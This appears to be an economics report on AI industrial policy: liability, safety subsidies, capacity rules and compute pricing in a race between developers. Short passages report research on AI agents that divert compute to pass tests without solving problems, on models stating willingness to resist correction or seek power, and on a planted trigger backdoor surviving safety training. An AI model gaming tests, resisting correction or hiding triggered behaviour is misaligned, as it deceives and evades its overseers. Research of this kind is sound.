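The analysis so far assumes that outsiders bear all the harm that developers don't pay for. Customers, unlike outsiders, can pass their losses back to the firm by paying less. *Markets, torts and social inefficiency* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) models customers who subtract their expected accident losses from what they will pay, so the firm bears that harm even if no court makes it pay.

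In the example, the right payments therefore depend on who bears the other half of the harm and what they know:

| Who bears the other half | Payment per unit (dollars) | Share of safety bill repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 25 | 1/2 |
| Customers who see each developer's safety effort | 30 | 0 |
| Customers who can't see it but expect the right level | 30 | 1/2 |
| Customers unaware of the harm | 25 | 1/2 |

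In the third row, customers pay less because they expect some harm, so the price already reflects it and s needs no deduction. But a developer that quietly cut its safety effort would not have to cut its price. Daughety and Reinganum point out that with no liability at all, such a firm would spend nothing on safety, and sensible customers would expect that. They also describe a model in which customers know only the industry's average safety. In a market of two, each developer would then get half the reward for its own effort, and the government should repay a quarter of the bill.

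Courts could also correct the third case. Baumann and Friehe's *Optimal Damages Multipliers in Oligopolistic Markets* shows that awards larger than the actual harm can bring producers to the optimal level of safety. In the version Daughety and Reinganum report, the multiplier is 1 + 1/(n + 1) for n firms, or 4/3 for two firms. The multiplier works because customers can't see how much effort producers put into safety. If they could, they would pay more for a product that came with larger compensation, which would cancel the effect of the higher awards.

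Even when customers can judge safety perfectly, a developer may provide the wrong amount of it. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, traces the problem to customers who would buy anyway, because the price doesn't reveal how much they value quality. How much a firm can charge for an improvement depends on how much the customer closest to leaving values it. Suppose a developer with 30 million sales could make an improvement for 60 million dollars. Customers value it at 4 dollars on average, or 120 million in total, but the customer closest to leaving values it at 1 dollar. With sales unchanged, the developer can raise its price by only 1 dollar and take in 30 million, so it doesn't make the improvement. To change that decision, the government would have to pay more than half the cost.

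In *Environmental Quality and Monopoly Pricing*, Amir, Gama and Maret (2019) restate Spence's result that, at a given output, a monopolist supplies too little quality if the average customer values an improvement more than the marginal customer does, and too much if the marginal customer values it more. If hospitals are a model's most committed buyers and also care most about errors, safety will be too low. If the most cautious people are the ones hesitating to subscribe, it may be too high. In the example, every unit carries the same expected harm, so average and marginal customers value safety equally and neither distortion arises.

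Amir and his co-authors also restate Spence's finding that a monopolist whose price is fixed always supplies too little quality. A government that buys AI services at a set price would therefore have to specify safety in the contract. A low price is not evidence of adequate quality. In one of their examples, the monopolist charges 2 for a product of the lowest quality, while a planner would charge 9 for one of the highest quality.

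Visible safety can make outsiders worse off, because a safer product sells more. Daughety and Reinganum compare petrol stations with a sleeping pill. Better seals on an underground tank protect the neighbours' water and hardly affect drivers, so they reduce harm to outsiders. Reducing the pill's common side effects attracts more users but may do nothing about a rare reaction that makes a user violent. If it doesn't, outsiders face more harm in total, and a planner who couldn't control sales might prefer less safety effort. Similarly, a government that repaid the cost of making a chatbot more reliable for its users could increase fraud against other people by attracting more users without making fraud harder.

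### Harm that does not grow in step with sales

If total harm is H(q, x) instead of h(x)q, the developer's share of it still determines the repayment, so σ = 1 − φ. The sales payment becomes

s = bq − (1 − φ)H_q

where H_q is the harm added by the last unit sold. Daughety and Reinganum use h(x)q² for harms that accumulate, for which the last unit does twice the average harm. A regulator who deducted the average would deduct only half of what it should. The scale effect is also less helpful. With h(x) again proportional to 1/x, a 43 percent rise in sales would increase total harm by 43 percent instead of 20.

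Hamilton finds that accumulating harm can even justify a tax on safety. If the fine for an accident charges every unit at the harm done by the last one, a firm pays more than the damage it causes. The firm then gains more than society does from avoiding accidents, so it spends too much on safety.

At the other extreme, harm may not depend on sales. For example, thieves who steal a model can do the same damage whether it had a thousand customers or a billion. The sales payment is then bq with no deduction. Subsidizing sales doesn't add to the harm or give the developer a reason to prevent it, so any improvement in safety has to come from the second instrument.

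Sometimes one developer's product makes another's more harmful. Suppose harm rises with the square of everyone's combined exposure, and each developer is liable for its own share of the total. With two developers, each takes into account only three quarters of the extra harm it causes, even if it pays its full liability. To correct this, Daughety and Reinganum would multiply each developer's liability by four thirds. If developers pay only half of what they are liable for, a subsidy that repays a share σ of safety costs would achieve the same result with σ at five eighths instead of one half.

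Risk can also come from how firms use computing capacity, whatever they sell. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that hand capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to unauthorised tasks, such as passing a test without solving the problem. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a loss that hits every firm becomes more likely. Paying all firms to check their agents more closely does not necessarily raise welfare, because as agents return to useful work, firms compete for labour and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which partly restores the agents' incentive to divert. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can raise welfare, because it reduces diversion and the risk of a shared loss without sacrificing useful production.

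## Support set before firms invest or build capacity

The payments worked out so far are based on the assumption that a developer chooses its safety effort and its sales at the same time. In practice, it trains a model, builds data centres and does much of its safety work well before it sells anything, and its rivals can often see what it has done. These earlier investments affect how hard its rivals compete, which gives the developer a second reason to invest. The right subsidy has to account for this.

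### Investment as a move against rivals

In the invented market without harm, with the 30-dollar output subsidy in place, each developer sells 30 million units at a price of 40 dollars, which equals its unit cost. One developer can now buy a software improvement that cuts its own unit cost to 37 dollars and does not help the other. If it buys the improvement, its sales rise to 32 million, its rival's fall to 29 million and the price falls to 39 dollars. Its profit rises by 124 million dollars, but welfare rises by only about 96 million.

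The improvement is worth about 124 million dollars to the developer. It would be worth about 92 million if the rival kept selling 30 million units, and the other 32 million comes from the rival selling less, which keeps the price higher. So if the improvement cost 110 million dollars, the developer would buy it and society would be 14 million worse off.

Without the output subsidy, the same improvement would be worth 84 million to the developer and about 86 million to society, so the conflict almost disappears. Sales are then too low, and investment does some extra good by raising them. The argument for discouraging investment therefore applies to a government that has already corrected output by other means.

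When developers compete on price, the incentive is reversed. If a developer lowers its costs and cuts its price, its rival cuts its price too, and the developer loses part of what it gained. A developer that foresees this invests less than the cost savings alone would justify. The economists Fudenberg and Tirole called the aggressive over-investor a "top dog" and the cautious under-investor a "puppy dog". In *Strategic Trade and Industrial Policy Towards Dynamic Oligopolies*, Neary and Leahy (2000) apply these terms to government policy, arguing that governments should restrain a top dog with an investment tax and encourage a puppy dog with a subsidy.

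Their framework also covers learning by doing, where early sales are a kind of investment because they lower a firm's later costs. Under quantity competition, a firm sells too much early on in order to intimidate its rival, so the early output subsidy should be smaller than it would otherwise be, whereas under price competition it should be larger. A government that pays for early deployment of AI, hoping that developers will learn from it, faces the same choice between a smaller and a larger subsidy.

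### Three orders of moves

The fullest treatment is Leahy and Neary's *Public Policy Towards R&D in Oligopolistic Industries*. In their model, n identical firms first do research and then compete in output or price. A unit of research lowers the firm's own cost by θ dollars on everything it sells. It also lowers each rival's unit cost by βθ dollars, where the spillover β runs from 0, when rivals learn nothing, to 1, when they gain as much as the firm that paid. The government can subsidise both output and research. The output subsidy is always the bq of the earlier section, but the research subsidy depends on who can commit to what:

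- **Everyone commits.** The government announces both subsidies, and each firm then fixes its research and its output together.
- **Only the government commits.** The government announces both subsidies, the firms do their research, and they compete once they have seen the results.
- **Nobody commits.** The government sets the research subsidy and the firms do their research. The government then sets the output subsidy, and the firms compete.

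If everyone commits, research cannot influence what rivals do, and spillovers are the only problem. One unit of research saves the other firms a total of (n − 1)βθq dollars. The firm that pays for the research ignores that saving, so the government should subsidize each unit by exactly that amount, which is zero without spillovers.

If only the government commits, research becomes a move in the later contest. Suppose there are two firms with identical products, linear demand and quantity competition, and one firm does enough research to lower its own unit cost by a dollar. The rival would respond by selling a third of a million units less, which is worth a third of a dollar on every unit the first firm sells. But the research also lowers the rival's cost by β dollars, which leads it to sell 2β/3 million units more. Per unit sold, the first firm's return is therefore

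1 + 1/3 − 2β/3

while society's return is 1 + β. The subsidy has to make up the difference, (5β − 1)/3. When β is below one fifth, this is negative and the government should tax research. With n firms the cut-off is 1/(n + 3), so the case for a tax gets narrower as firms are added. Under ordinary price competition there is no such case, and Leahy and Neary find that research always deserves a subsidy.

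If nobody commits, the firms have a third reason to invest. The best output subsidy is larger when costs are lower, because the efficient level of sales is then higher, so a firm can raise its own subsidy by investing more. In the example of the software improvement, the developer's lower cost would lead the government to raise the subsidy from 30 to 30.75 dollars a unit. The improvement would then be worth 140 million dollars to the developer instead of 124 million, although its value to society would hardly change. To restrain this incentive, the government has to set a lower research subsidy or a higher tax from the start.

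The table gives the best research subsidy for two firms under quantity competition, as a multiple of θq, the amount a unit of research saves the firm on its own sales. Negative numbers are taxes.

| Spillover, β | Everyone commits | Only the government commits | Nobody commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

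At a spillover of one half, a firm's research helps its rival just enough to offset the pressure it puts on the rival to sell less, so the first two columns agree. Above one half, research makes the rival sell more. Firms then do less research, and the subsidy has to be larger than spillovers alone would require.

In this model, a government that cannot commit still reaches the first best, because it has two instruments for two decisions and can anticipate what the firms will try. But *The Failure of Strategic Industrial Policies Due to the Manipulation by Firms* (Karp and Perloff, 1993), which studies rivalry over many periods, finds that investment subsidies may become completely ineffective as the government's period of commitment shrinks to nothing, although output subsidies keep working. This is a serious objection to support that relies on a later government keeping earlier promises,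 since a data centre or a safety team lasts longer than most budgets.

### A research subsidy on its own

Governments often pay for research without subsidising sales. Leahy and Neary simulate this for two firms that compete on quantity, and compare the resulting welfare with the first best and with welfare under a cartel that chooses both research and output to maximise joint profit. By their formulas, the best research subsidy closes only 56 percent of the gap between cartel welfare and the first best when there are no spillovers, falling to 45 percent when spillovers are complete.

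Much of that improvement would happen without the subsidy. When there are no spillovers, two competing firms close 56 percent of the gap on their own, and the best research subsidy is zero. At a spillover of one half, they close about 25 percent alone and 55 percent with the subsidy. The subsidy is most useful where firms would otherwise wait for each other's discoveries, but it cannot remove the mark-up that keeps sales too low. With many firms, the mark-up is small, and a research subsidy can bring the market close to the first best.

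Another way to deal with spillovers is to let firms plan their research jointly while still competing for customers. At least in the linear case, this raises research, output and welfare if the spillover is above one half and lowers them below that. Below one half, research takes sales from the other firm, so partners who care about joint profit do less of it. Leahy and Neary are sceptical about paying for cooperation, because joint research is always profitable for the firms, which would do it without a subsidy unless competition law stopped them.

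### What changes for safety effort

These results apply to safety when safety effort lowers the developer's own expected costs. Leahy and Neary's θ is then −φh′(x), the amount that a unit of safety effort saves the developer per sale. Their model doesn't include harm to outsiders, but the first-best payments from the previous section show how to add it.

In that section's example, where φ is one half, a unit of safety effort costs a developer 150 million dollars and saves it 75 million at the efficient outcome, so the government repays the other half. If each developer instead completes its safety work first and its rival can see it, a developer that expects to pay less for accidents can afford to sell more, and its rival sells less. The developer's return on the safety effort then rises by a third, to 100 million dollars, and the government needs to repay only a third of the cost.

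If the government also waits to set the sales payment until it has seen the safety work, it does not need to repay anything. That payment includes a deduction for the harm each sale does to outsiders, so safer models earn a larger payment. The general rules for this market, given below, assume that both developers receive the same payment per unit.

| When developers choose safety | Share of the safety bill to repay | If φ = 1/4 | If φ = 1/2 |
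|---|---|---|---|
| Together with output | 1 − φ | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Before output, with the sales payment already fixed | 1 − 4φ/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Before the government sets the sales payment | 1/2 − φ | 1/4 | 0 |

Repaying 1 − φ of the bill is a much larger mistake when the government sets the sales payment afterwards than when that payment is already fixed. With the payment fixed at 25 dollars, repaying half the bill leads each developer to buy 2.32 units of effort instead of 2, and welfare falls by about 1 percent, from 1,200 to 1,187 million dollars. If the government sets the payment afterwards, the same repayment leads each developer to buy 2.90 units, and welfare is 1,121 million dollars.

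In the second row, the formula gives a tax on safety once developers bear more than three quarters of the harm. This strange result holds only if the government also pays the full sales subsidy. If the government can't subsidise sales, the best repayment in the example with φ = 1/2 rises from a third to about 41 percent, because safer developers sell more in a market where too little is sold. The strategic motive then mostly helps. With no support of any kind, it raises safety effort from 1.17 to 1.36 units and welfare from 977 to about 1,030 million dollars.

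Under price competition the correction again reverses, and the government should repay more than 1 − φ. When a developer's expected accident costs fall, it charges less and its rival responds by cutting its own price, so the developer invests too little in safety. Using the earlier measure of how similar two products are, with e = 0.9 and φ = 1/2, the government should repay 37 percent under quantity competition and 63 percent under price competition. If the products are only half alike (e = 0.5), the shares are 47 and 53 percent, so a regulator who doesn't know how the developers compete could repay half and be within 3 percentage points of the right share.

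The government should repay a larger share of the bill when safety research is published. If φ is one half and everything one developer learns protects its rival's users equally well, the government should repay three quarters of the bill when everyone commits and five sixths when only the government does.

This reasoning does not apply in three cases. If safety work is confidential, rivals can't respond to it, so the share stays at 1 − φ. The share also stays at 1 − φ if safety adds to the cost of every unit, as human review of each answer would, and the sales payment is fixed in advance. A developer that wants low unit costs to intimidate its rival then weighs the cost of review against the accidents it prevents exactly as before. Finally, if outsiders bear all the harm, safety saves the developer nothing and gives it no advantage over its rival.

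### Capacity that comes before price

Investing in capacity differs from investing in research because a data centre limits how much a developer can sell. Kreps and Scheinkman's *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes* shows that if firms first fix how much they can supply and then compete on price, the result is the same as if they had competed on quantity.

Suppose the 40-dollar unit cost in the invented market consists of 15 dollars for building capacity and 25 dollars for running it, and each developer has built enough capacity for 20 million units. At a price of 60 dollars, both sell everything they can supply. Neither gains by cutting its price, because it has nothing more to sell, or by raising it, because it would lose too many customers. The price therefore stays 20 dollars above unit cost even though the developers compete on price.

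*Strategic Trade Policies with Endogenous Mode of Competition* (Maggi, 1996) models firms that can exceed their planned capacity at an extra cost. When that cost is small, capacity hardly matters and the outcome is that of price competition. As the cost rises, the outcome moves towards quantity competition. (A shortage of chips would push AI in that direction, since a developer that had sold out could not expand quickly.) Maggi found that a capacity subsidy can raise the home country's income in either case, so a government could use one without knowing which outcome prevails.

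This is the best argument in the export literature for supporting data centres instead of sales, but Neary and Leahy point out that it holds only when the government cannot also tax or subsidise exports. If it can, the best policy under quantity competition combines an export subsidy with a tax on investment. In their simulation of quantity competition, the best investment subsidy on its own is much smaller than this tax and leaves the country only slightly better off than free trade.

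A capacity subsidy also has a limit that a sales subsidy does not. In the invented market, a subsidy of 15 dollars per unit of capacity makes capacity free. Each developer then builds capacity for 25 million units and sells them all at 50 dollars, which raises welfare from 1,600 to 1,750 million dollars. But the efficient quantity is 30 million units per developer. If the government gave each developer capacity for 30 million, some would sit idle, because at a running cost of 25 dollars per unit, each developer profits most by selling only 25 million. To raise sales further, the government would have to pay developers to use the capacity.

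Capacity can also matter because it shortens queues, even when no firm sells out. In *Capacity and Price Competition in Markets with Congestion Effects*, Harks and Schedel (2020) study firms that compete for a fixed number of customers by choosing capacity and price at the same time, with cloud computing as one application. Customers dislike both waiting and paying. The market has a single equilibrium, which can be arbitrarily inefficient. Harks and Schedel don't study subsidies, but their result is a reason not to assume that competition alone will lead to roughly the right amount of capacity.

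### Requiring capacity instead of paying for it

Zou (2026), in *Regulating a Monopolist through Capacity Control*, asks what a regulator should do if it can specify how much capacity a firm builds but not how much the firm then sells. Only the firm knows its running cost. In the basic model, the regulator can't pay or charge the firm, so it can only decide which capacity levels to allow.

A minimum-capacity requirement can raise sales because the firm has already paid to build by the time it decides how much to sell. In the invented market, a single developer serving everyone would build for 30 million units if left alone, since it counts the full 40 dollars of building and running costs per unit. Once the capacity exists, it counts only the 25 dollars of running cost and would want to sell 37.5 million. Requiring it to build for 35 million therefore adds 5 million to its sales. A requirement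 of 45 million would raise sales only to 37.5 million and leave the rest of the capacity idle.

Zou proves that, under certain conditions on demand and on how common high-cost firms are, the regulator can do no better than set one minimum capacity for all firms. Low-cost firms build more than the minimum anyway. Mid-cost firms build exactly the minimum and use all of it. Under further conditions, firms with the highest costs build the minimum knowing they will leave part of it unused, though they still sell more than they would have without the rule. It would be cheaper to let those firms build less, but the regulator can't tell which firms they are. If it allowed a smaller capacity, firms that would have fully used the larger one would choose the smaller one too.

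A minimum capacity requirement may still be useful when the regulator can also pay subsidies. In one of Zou's cases, the regulator repays low-cost firms for capacity above the minimum and pays high-cost firms nothing, and the high-cost firms still have idle capacity. Zou mentions a 2025 policy in China's Hunan province that repays 10 percent of eligible construction spending on large, energy-efficient AI computing centres, up to 20 million yuan. There are also reports of underused AI computing capacity across China. According to Zou's analysis, a well-designed requirement can leave machines idle, so idle machines don't prove that such a policy has failed or that it has worked.

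The model has one firm, no accidents and no use for spare capacity. An AI developer could use idle computers to train its next AI system, which makes the effect on safety much harder to predict. The argument about sunk costs still suggests how a safety requirement might work. If a government made developers set aside computers only for safety research, developers would run each computer only if the benefit to themselves exceeded the cost of running it, and would leave the rest idle however large the requirement.

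### Governments that subsidise against each other

The World Trade Organization bans direct export subsidies but not investment subsidies, so governments that want to help their exporters have a reason to pay for research and capacity. Leahy and Neary (2009), in *Multilateral Subsidy Games*, ask whether a group of countries would be better off banning investment subsidies too. In their model, each country has one firm, and no government can subsidise output. The governments choose investment subsidies, the firms invest, and then the firms compete in a shared market.

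The effect of a subsidy on other countries depends on whether one firm's investment raises or lowers its rivals' profits. Under quantity competition with linear demand, investment raises rivals' profits when the spillover β is greater than e/2, where e measures product similarity. Suppose first that governments care only about profits. Every government then subsidises, whatever the spillover. If β is below e/2, each subsidy hurts the other countries, so governments together pay too much and a ban would make all of them better off. The best joint policy would be a tax. If β is above e/2, each subsidy helps the other countries, so governments pay too little and a ban would make things worse. The pattern is the same under price competition, but the spillover has to be higher before investment helps rivals.

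The case for a ban is weaker when governments count the benefit to their customers, because investment lowers prices that are too high. With two countries and identical products, governments that ignore their customers pay too much whenever β is below one half. If they count customers in full, they pay too much only when β is below one fifth, and even then the best joint policy is a smaller subsidy rather than a tax. With more countries, a tax can be the best joint policy, but only when spillovers are very small. For identical products, the cut-off for β is highest with four or five countries, at one twelfth.

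For AI, this suggests that governments will tend to subsidize too much investment that mainly takes business from foreign developers, such as proprietary ways of running models more cheaply, and too little safety research that foreign developers can use. Leahy and Neary leave out accidents. If an accident in one country can hurt people in others, a government that considers only its own residents has another reason to spend too little on prevention.

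## Cheaper compute in a race between developers

In the earlier sections, developers competed for customers and benefited from safety effort because it lowered their accident costs. They may also be racing for something only one of them can have, such as a lasting technical lead. Their main input is computing power, which they can use either to win or to make their systems safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, models this race to find when cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely.

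### The model

Each developer buys compute at a price of r per unit. It uses x units for safety work and y units to improve its system's performance, and all developers choose at the same time. Performance is

v = B y^γ

where B is the developer's productivity and γ is the compute elasticity of performance, meaning that 1 percent more compute raises performance by about γ percent. This form follows the scaling laws that researchers have measured for neural networks. Safety is

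z = A x^α v^(−τ)

where z is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. Odds of 4, for example, mean four chances in five of avoiding one. A is the productivity of safety work, and α is its compute elasticity. The safety-performance trade-off is τ. If τ is 1, a system that performs 1 percent better has 1 percent lower odds of being safe, unless the developer adds safety compute. The trade-off can also be zero or negative, for instance if customers refuse to buy self-driving cars that are not both capable and safe.

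With two developers, the first one's chance of winning is its share of total performance:

w₁ = v₁/(v₁ + v₂)

If both double their performance, neither gains. The prize is worth 1, and the winner gets it only if there is no disaster. A disaster costs each developer D. If Z is the chance that nobody causes one, a developer's expected payoff is

Zw − (1 − Z)D − r(x + y)

Jensen and colleagues add up the risk in two ways. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins, so Z is the product of both developers' chances of being safe:

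Z = z₁/(1 + z₁) × z₂/(1 + z₂)

In the other version, only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Z is then the average of the two chances, weighted by each developer's chance of winning. A developer collects the prize if it wins and its system is safe.

In both versions, developers spend too little on safety even by their own standards. Jensen's post *Safety and performance with competing managers* gives an example. Two developers each earn 1 if both act safely. Either can take an action that triples its own payoff but has a one in two chance of leaving everyone with nothing. If only one takes the risk, it expects 1.5 and the other expects 0.5. If both do, each expects 0.75. Each does better by taking the risk whatever the other does, so both take it and expect less than if both had acted safely.

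### The condition on the price of compute

Substituting the formula for performance into the one for safety gives

z = (A/B^τ) x^α y^(−τγ)

If a developer doubles all its compute and keeps the split the same, it multiplies its odds of safety by 2^(α − τγ). Suppose both elasticities, α and γ, are 0.5, so that quadrupling compute doubles performance. If the trade-off τ is 0.5, doubling all compute multiplies the odds by 2^0.25, or about 1.19. If τ is 1.5, it multiplies them by 2^(−0.25), or about 0.84, because the system's better performance lowers the odds by more than the extra safety work raises them.

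This leads to the paper's central result. When the developers are identical, dearer compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if

τ > α/γ

With equal elasticities, the dividing line is a trade-off of 1. The result holds for both ways of adding up risk.

Developers also change how they split their compute when its price changes, so the simple doubling is not the whole story. In the main version of the model, each developer's best choice satisfies two conditions:

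rx = αZ(w + D)/(1 + z)

ry = γZ[w(1 − w) − τ(w + D)/(1 + z)]

The left-hand sides are what the developer spends on safety and on performance. In a disaster, the developer would lose its chance of the prize and also incur D, so w + D appears in both conditions. The term w(1 − w) is the competitive reward for better performance, and the term after it is the resulting loss of safety.

Dividing one condition by the other removes r, so the price affects the split only through the odds z. If τ equals α/γ, the odds depend only on the split. The price then affects neither the split nor the odds, so identical developers are exactly as safe with cheap compute as with expensive compute.

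A hypothetical race between two identical developers shows the size of the effect. Both have elasticities of 0.5, and a disaster would cause each of them a loss equal to a tenth of the prize (D = 0.1). For each trade-off, A is set so that both developers start with odds of 4, so the initial chance of a disaster is 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent.

| Trade-off, τ | Disaster risk at full price | At half price | At a tenth of the price | Share of compute used for safety, full price to a tenth |
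|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 33% | 26% | 39% to 29% |
| 1 | 36% | 36% | 36% | 48% to 48% |
| 1.5 | 36% | 37% | 40% | 63% to 75% |

In the last row, cheaper compute leads developers to use a larger share of it for safety, but the risk still rises. A government that judged its policy by that share would be wrong about whether the policy raised or lowered risk in both the first row and the last.

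The changes are also smaller than in the doubling calculation. With a trade-off of 1.5, halving the price lowers each developer's odds from 4 to about 3.8, whereas doubling compute with a fixed split would lower them to 3.4.

### Support for one developer only

A government could give cheap compute to a single developer. Jensen and colleagues find that if a disaster costs developers something (D is above zero), a large enough subsidy to one of them brings the chance of a disaster as close to zero as the government likes. A small one can raise it. In the invented race with a trade-off of 1.5, lowering the price for one developer while its rival keeps paying the full price has these effects:

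| Supported developer pays about | Its chance of winning | Its odds of safety | Rival's odds of safety | Disaster risk | Cost to the government (prize = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | 50% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 36.0% | 0 |
| 1/2 | 55% | 4.1 | 3.8 | 36.5% | 0.06 |
| 1/4 | 60% | 4.3 | 3.6 | 36.5% | 0.17 |
| 1/22 | 70% | 5.3 | 3.4 | 35.2% | 1.0 |
| 1/210 | 80% | 7.7 | 3.4 | 31.6% | 7.8 |
| 1/7,000 | 90% | 15.7 | 4.1 | 24.5% | 163 |

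The supported developer becomes safer from the start, because it can pull ahead and still have compute left over for safety. Its rival cuts corners on safety to stay in the race, and at first this loss of safety outweighs the supported developer's gain. When the rival has almost no chance of winning, it gains little from cutting corners but would still lose D in a disaster, so it settles for a weaker and safer system.

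Jensen's summary of the paper, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, warns that safety can be especially bad when one developer has only a small advantage, and that the result on large subsidies is of little use to a government that can't afford an enormous one. The last column of the table supports this. The government would have to spend almost eight times the value of the prize to lower the risk by less than five percentage points. With a trade-off of 1, an 80 percent chance of winning would still cost 1.8 times the value of the prize.

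When any developer can cause a disaster, the result on large subsidies also depends on the trade-off between performance and safety being positive. No developer will spend more than 1 + D, the difference between the best and worst outcomes. So if performance has no effect on safety, the unsupported rival's odds of avoiding a disaster can't exceed A((1 + D)/r)^α. The rival therefore still poses some risk, however safe the supported developer becomes.

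### Which developer to support

Developers usually differ, so a government with a modest budget has to decide which of them to help, if any. Jensen and colleagues compare subsidies that halve the price of compute for one developer. In one set of comparisons, one developer's productivity parameter, B, is twice the other's.

When the trade-off is moderately strong, subsidising only the more productive developer is best. The leader is then under less pressure and can move compute from performance to safety. A subsidy to the weaker developer would bring the two closer together and push both to cut corners on safety. When the trade-off is stronger still, it is best to subsidise neither, though subsidising the leader is better than subsidising the weaker developer.

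When the trade-off is weak and any developer can cause a disaster, the advice changes to supporting the laggard. Both developers are then willing to invest in safety, and a wider gap between them mainly pushes the laggard to take risks. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the laggard's shortcuts matter less, and supporting the more productive developer is better whenever τ is above −1. Neary's advice to exporting countries also favoured the stronger firm, but the reason was profit.

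Supporting the developer that cares most about safety can backfire. Suppose one developer expects to lose more from a disaster than its rival expects to lose. If the government gives the more cautious developer cheap compute, the rival takes more risks to catch up. If the government supports the rival instead, the rival can take fewer risks, and the cautious developer gives up little of its safety to keep pace.

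The hypothetical race shows both patterns. In the table, any developer can cause a disaster and the trade-off is 1, so an equal price cut for identical developers would change nothing.

| How the developers differ | Disaster risk if both pay full price | If the first developer pays half | If the second developer pays half |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first is twice as productive | 40.2% | 39.0% | 41.0% |
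| A disaster costs the first 0.5 and the second 0.1 | 32.3% | 32.7% | 31.5% |

In the second row, supporting the cautious developer raises its odds of safety from 5.3 to 5.5 but lowers its rival's from 4.1 to 3.9. Supporting the rival raises the rival's odds to 4.5 and lowers the cautious developer's by only about 0.1.

This does not always hold. In the paper, when risks are independent, supporting the cautious developer is worse if the trade-off is weak but can be better if it is stronger, for instance when safety work is very productive or compute is expensive to begin with. In the post *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, Jensen also considers a cautious developer with other strengths. If it is more productive at raising performance, it should get the cheaper compute for a middle range of trade-offs. If it is more productive at safety work, supporting its rival is still better,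 which Jensen calls counterintuitive.

A developer can also be cautious because it thinks safety is hard to achieve, which in the model means it believes A is low. Jensen and colleagues give an example in which the true value is 10, one developer knows this, and the other believes A is higher. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the second developer is far too optimistic, the government should support the first, because a developer that thinks safety is almost effortless would spend very little of its extra compute on it. If the second developer is only somewhat too optimistic, supporting it can be the better choice. If any developer can cause a disaster, they find no such rule, even for extreme optimism.

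So a government has to know why a developer is cautious and whether the loser of the race is dangerous too. Jensen notes that much of the result may depend on the second question. In an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, only the most capable developer can cause a disaster, and a developer that knows it can't win drops out. In Jensen's model, a developer that is behind always has a reason to buy at least a little performance, which makes it less safe.

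### How far to trust the results

Jensen and colleagues tested their claims numerically because they could not solve the model with a formula. A computer started from a guess and repeatedly replaced each developer's plan with its best response to the other's. When the plans stopped changing, they formed a Nash equilibrium. The researchers accepted a claim if it held at every set of parameter values they tried. They describe the claims as robust observations about the model, not strict mathematical results.

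Algebra can replace part of this search for the condition on prices. The two spending conditions show that the price has no effect when τ equals α/γ, and that for identical developers in the main version, more expensive compute always makes a disaster less likely when τ is above α/γ. The advice on which developer to support has no comparable proof. In the invented race, the choice of developer also moved the risk by only one or two percentage points, much less than anyone's uncertainty about α, γ and τ.

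Several assumptions matter more than the lack of proof. The model has a fixed set of developers, so cheap compute can't bring in a new competitor, and even an enormous subsidy can't make the rival quit. The prize is also fixed. If better performance were valuable in itself, a developer with a large lead would have a reason to keep improving performance, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their result on very large subsidies would no longer strictly hold.

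The developers also choose only once, so they can't watch each other, slow down together or build up safety knowledge over time. Since compute is the only input, the model can't represent a safety team that is short of researchers or ideas.

The government in the model aims only to avoid disasters. It ignores what customers gain from better AI and what the subsidy costs taxpayers, both of which count towards welfare in the earlier sections. If the trade-off is above the line, this government does best by making compute more expensive, even where developers with market power already sell too little. A full calculation would weigh the lower risk against the lost sales.

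### Does safety work scale with compute?

The model's results depend on how much a developer can improve safety by using more compute. In 2023 there was little evidence about this. Jensen and colleagues cite two papers by Anthropic researchers in which some safety scores improved with scale, but note that in one of them the researchers varied the size of the AI model rather than the compute.

Researchers can test the condition on prices without measuring α, γ and τ separately. To keep its odds of safety constant as it puts more compute into performance, a developer has to increase safety compute in proportion to y^(τγ/α). That exponent is above 1 exactly when τ is above α/γ, so researchers only need to find out whether the safety compute needed to meet a fixed safety target grows faster or slower than the compute for performance.

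The closest measurements are in Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026). One set reuses data from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, for which Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained models of many sizes to resist hostile inputs. Larger models needed fewer training examples but more compute. Canale calculates that the compute needed to cut the success rate of attacks on a spam filter to 10 percent grew as the 0.60 power of model size. Compute for the original training grew in proportion to size, so the compute for defence fell as a share of it, from about 0.3 percent for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest.

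Canale then trained a family of open models, Qwen2.5, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

| Problem to correct | Exponent for the compute needed | Is it below 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on a spam filter | 0.60 | Yes |
| False answers | −0.05 | Yes |
| Stated willingness to seek power, wealth or survival, or to resist correction | 0.48 | Yes |
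| Agreeing with whatever the user believes | 0.89 | Unclear |

Taken at face value, these results imply that cheaper compute improves safety for at least three problems. The case may be even stronger for developers that increase training data in proportion to model size. Their training compute grows with the square of model size, so cheaper compute would do harm only if the exponent exceeded 2.

There are good reasons not to apply this to frontier systems. The exponents for false answers and for stated willingness rose among the larger models, and Canale's estimates for the largest are close to 1, with wide margins of error. If several problems need correcting and their costs add up, the one whose cost grows fastest eventually accounts for most of the total, so averaging the four exponents would be misleading. The measurements also leave out the work of finding problems.

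That omission matters most for hidden faults. Canale planted a behaviour that appeared only when a prompt contained a trigger. When the training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every model size, but without it the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. For a fault that nobody has found, α may be close to zero, in which case cheaper compute increases the risk at any positive trade-off.

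A fixed error rate also doesn't guarantee fixed odds of a disaster. If one action in a thousand is bad, a model that can run a company's computer network can do more damage than a spam filter can. The measured exponents therefore leave out part of what τ is meant to capture.

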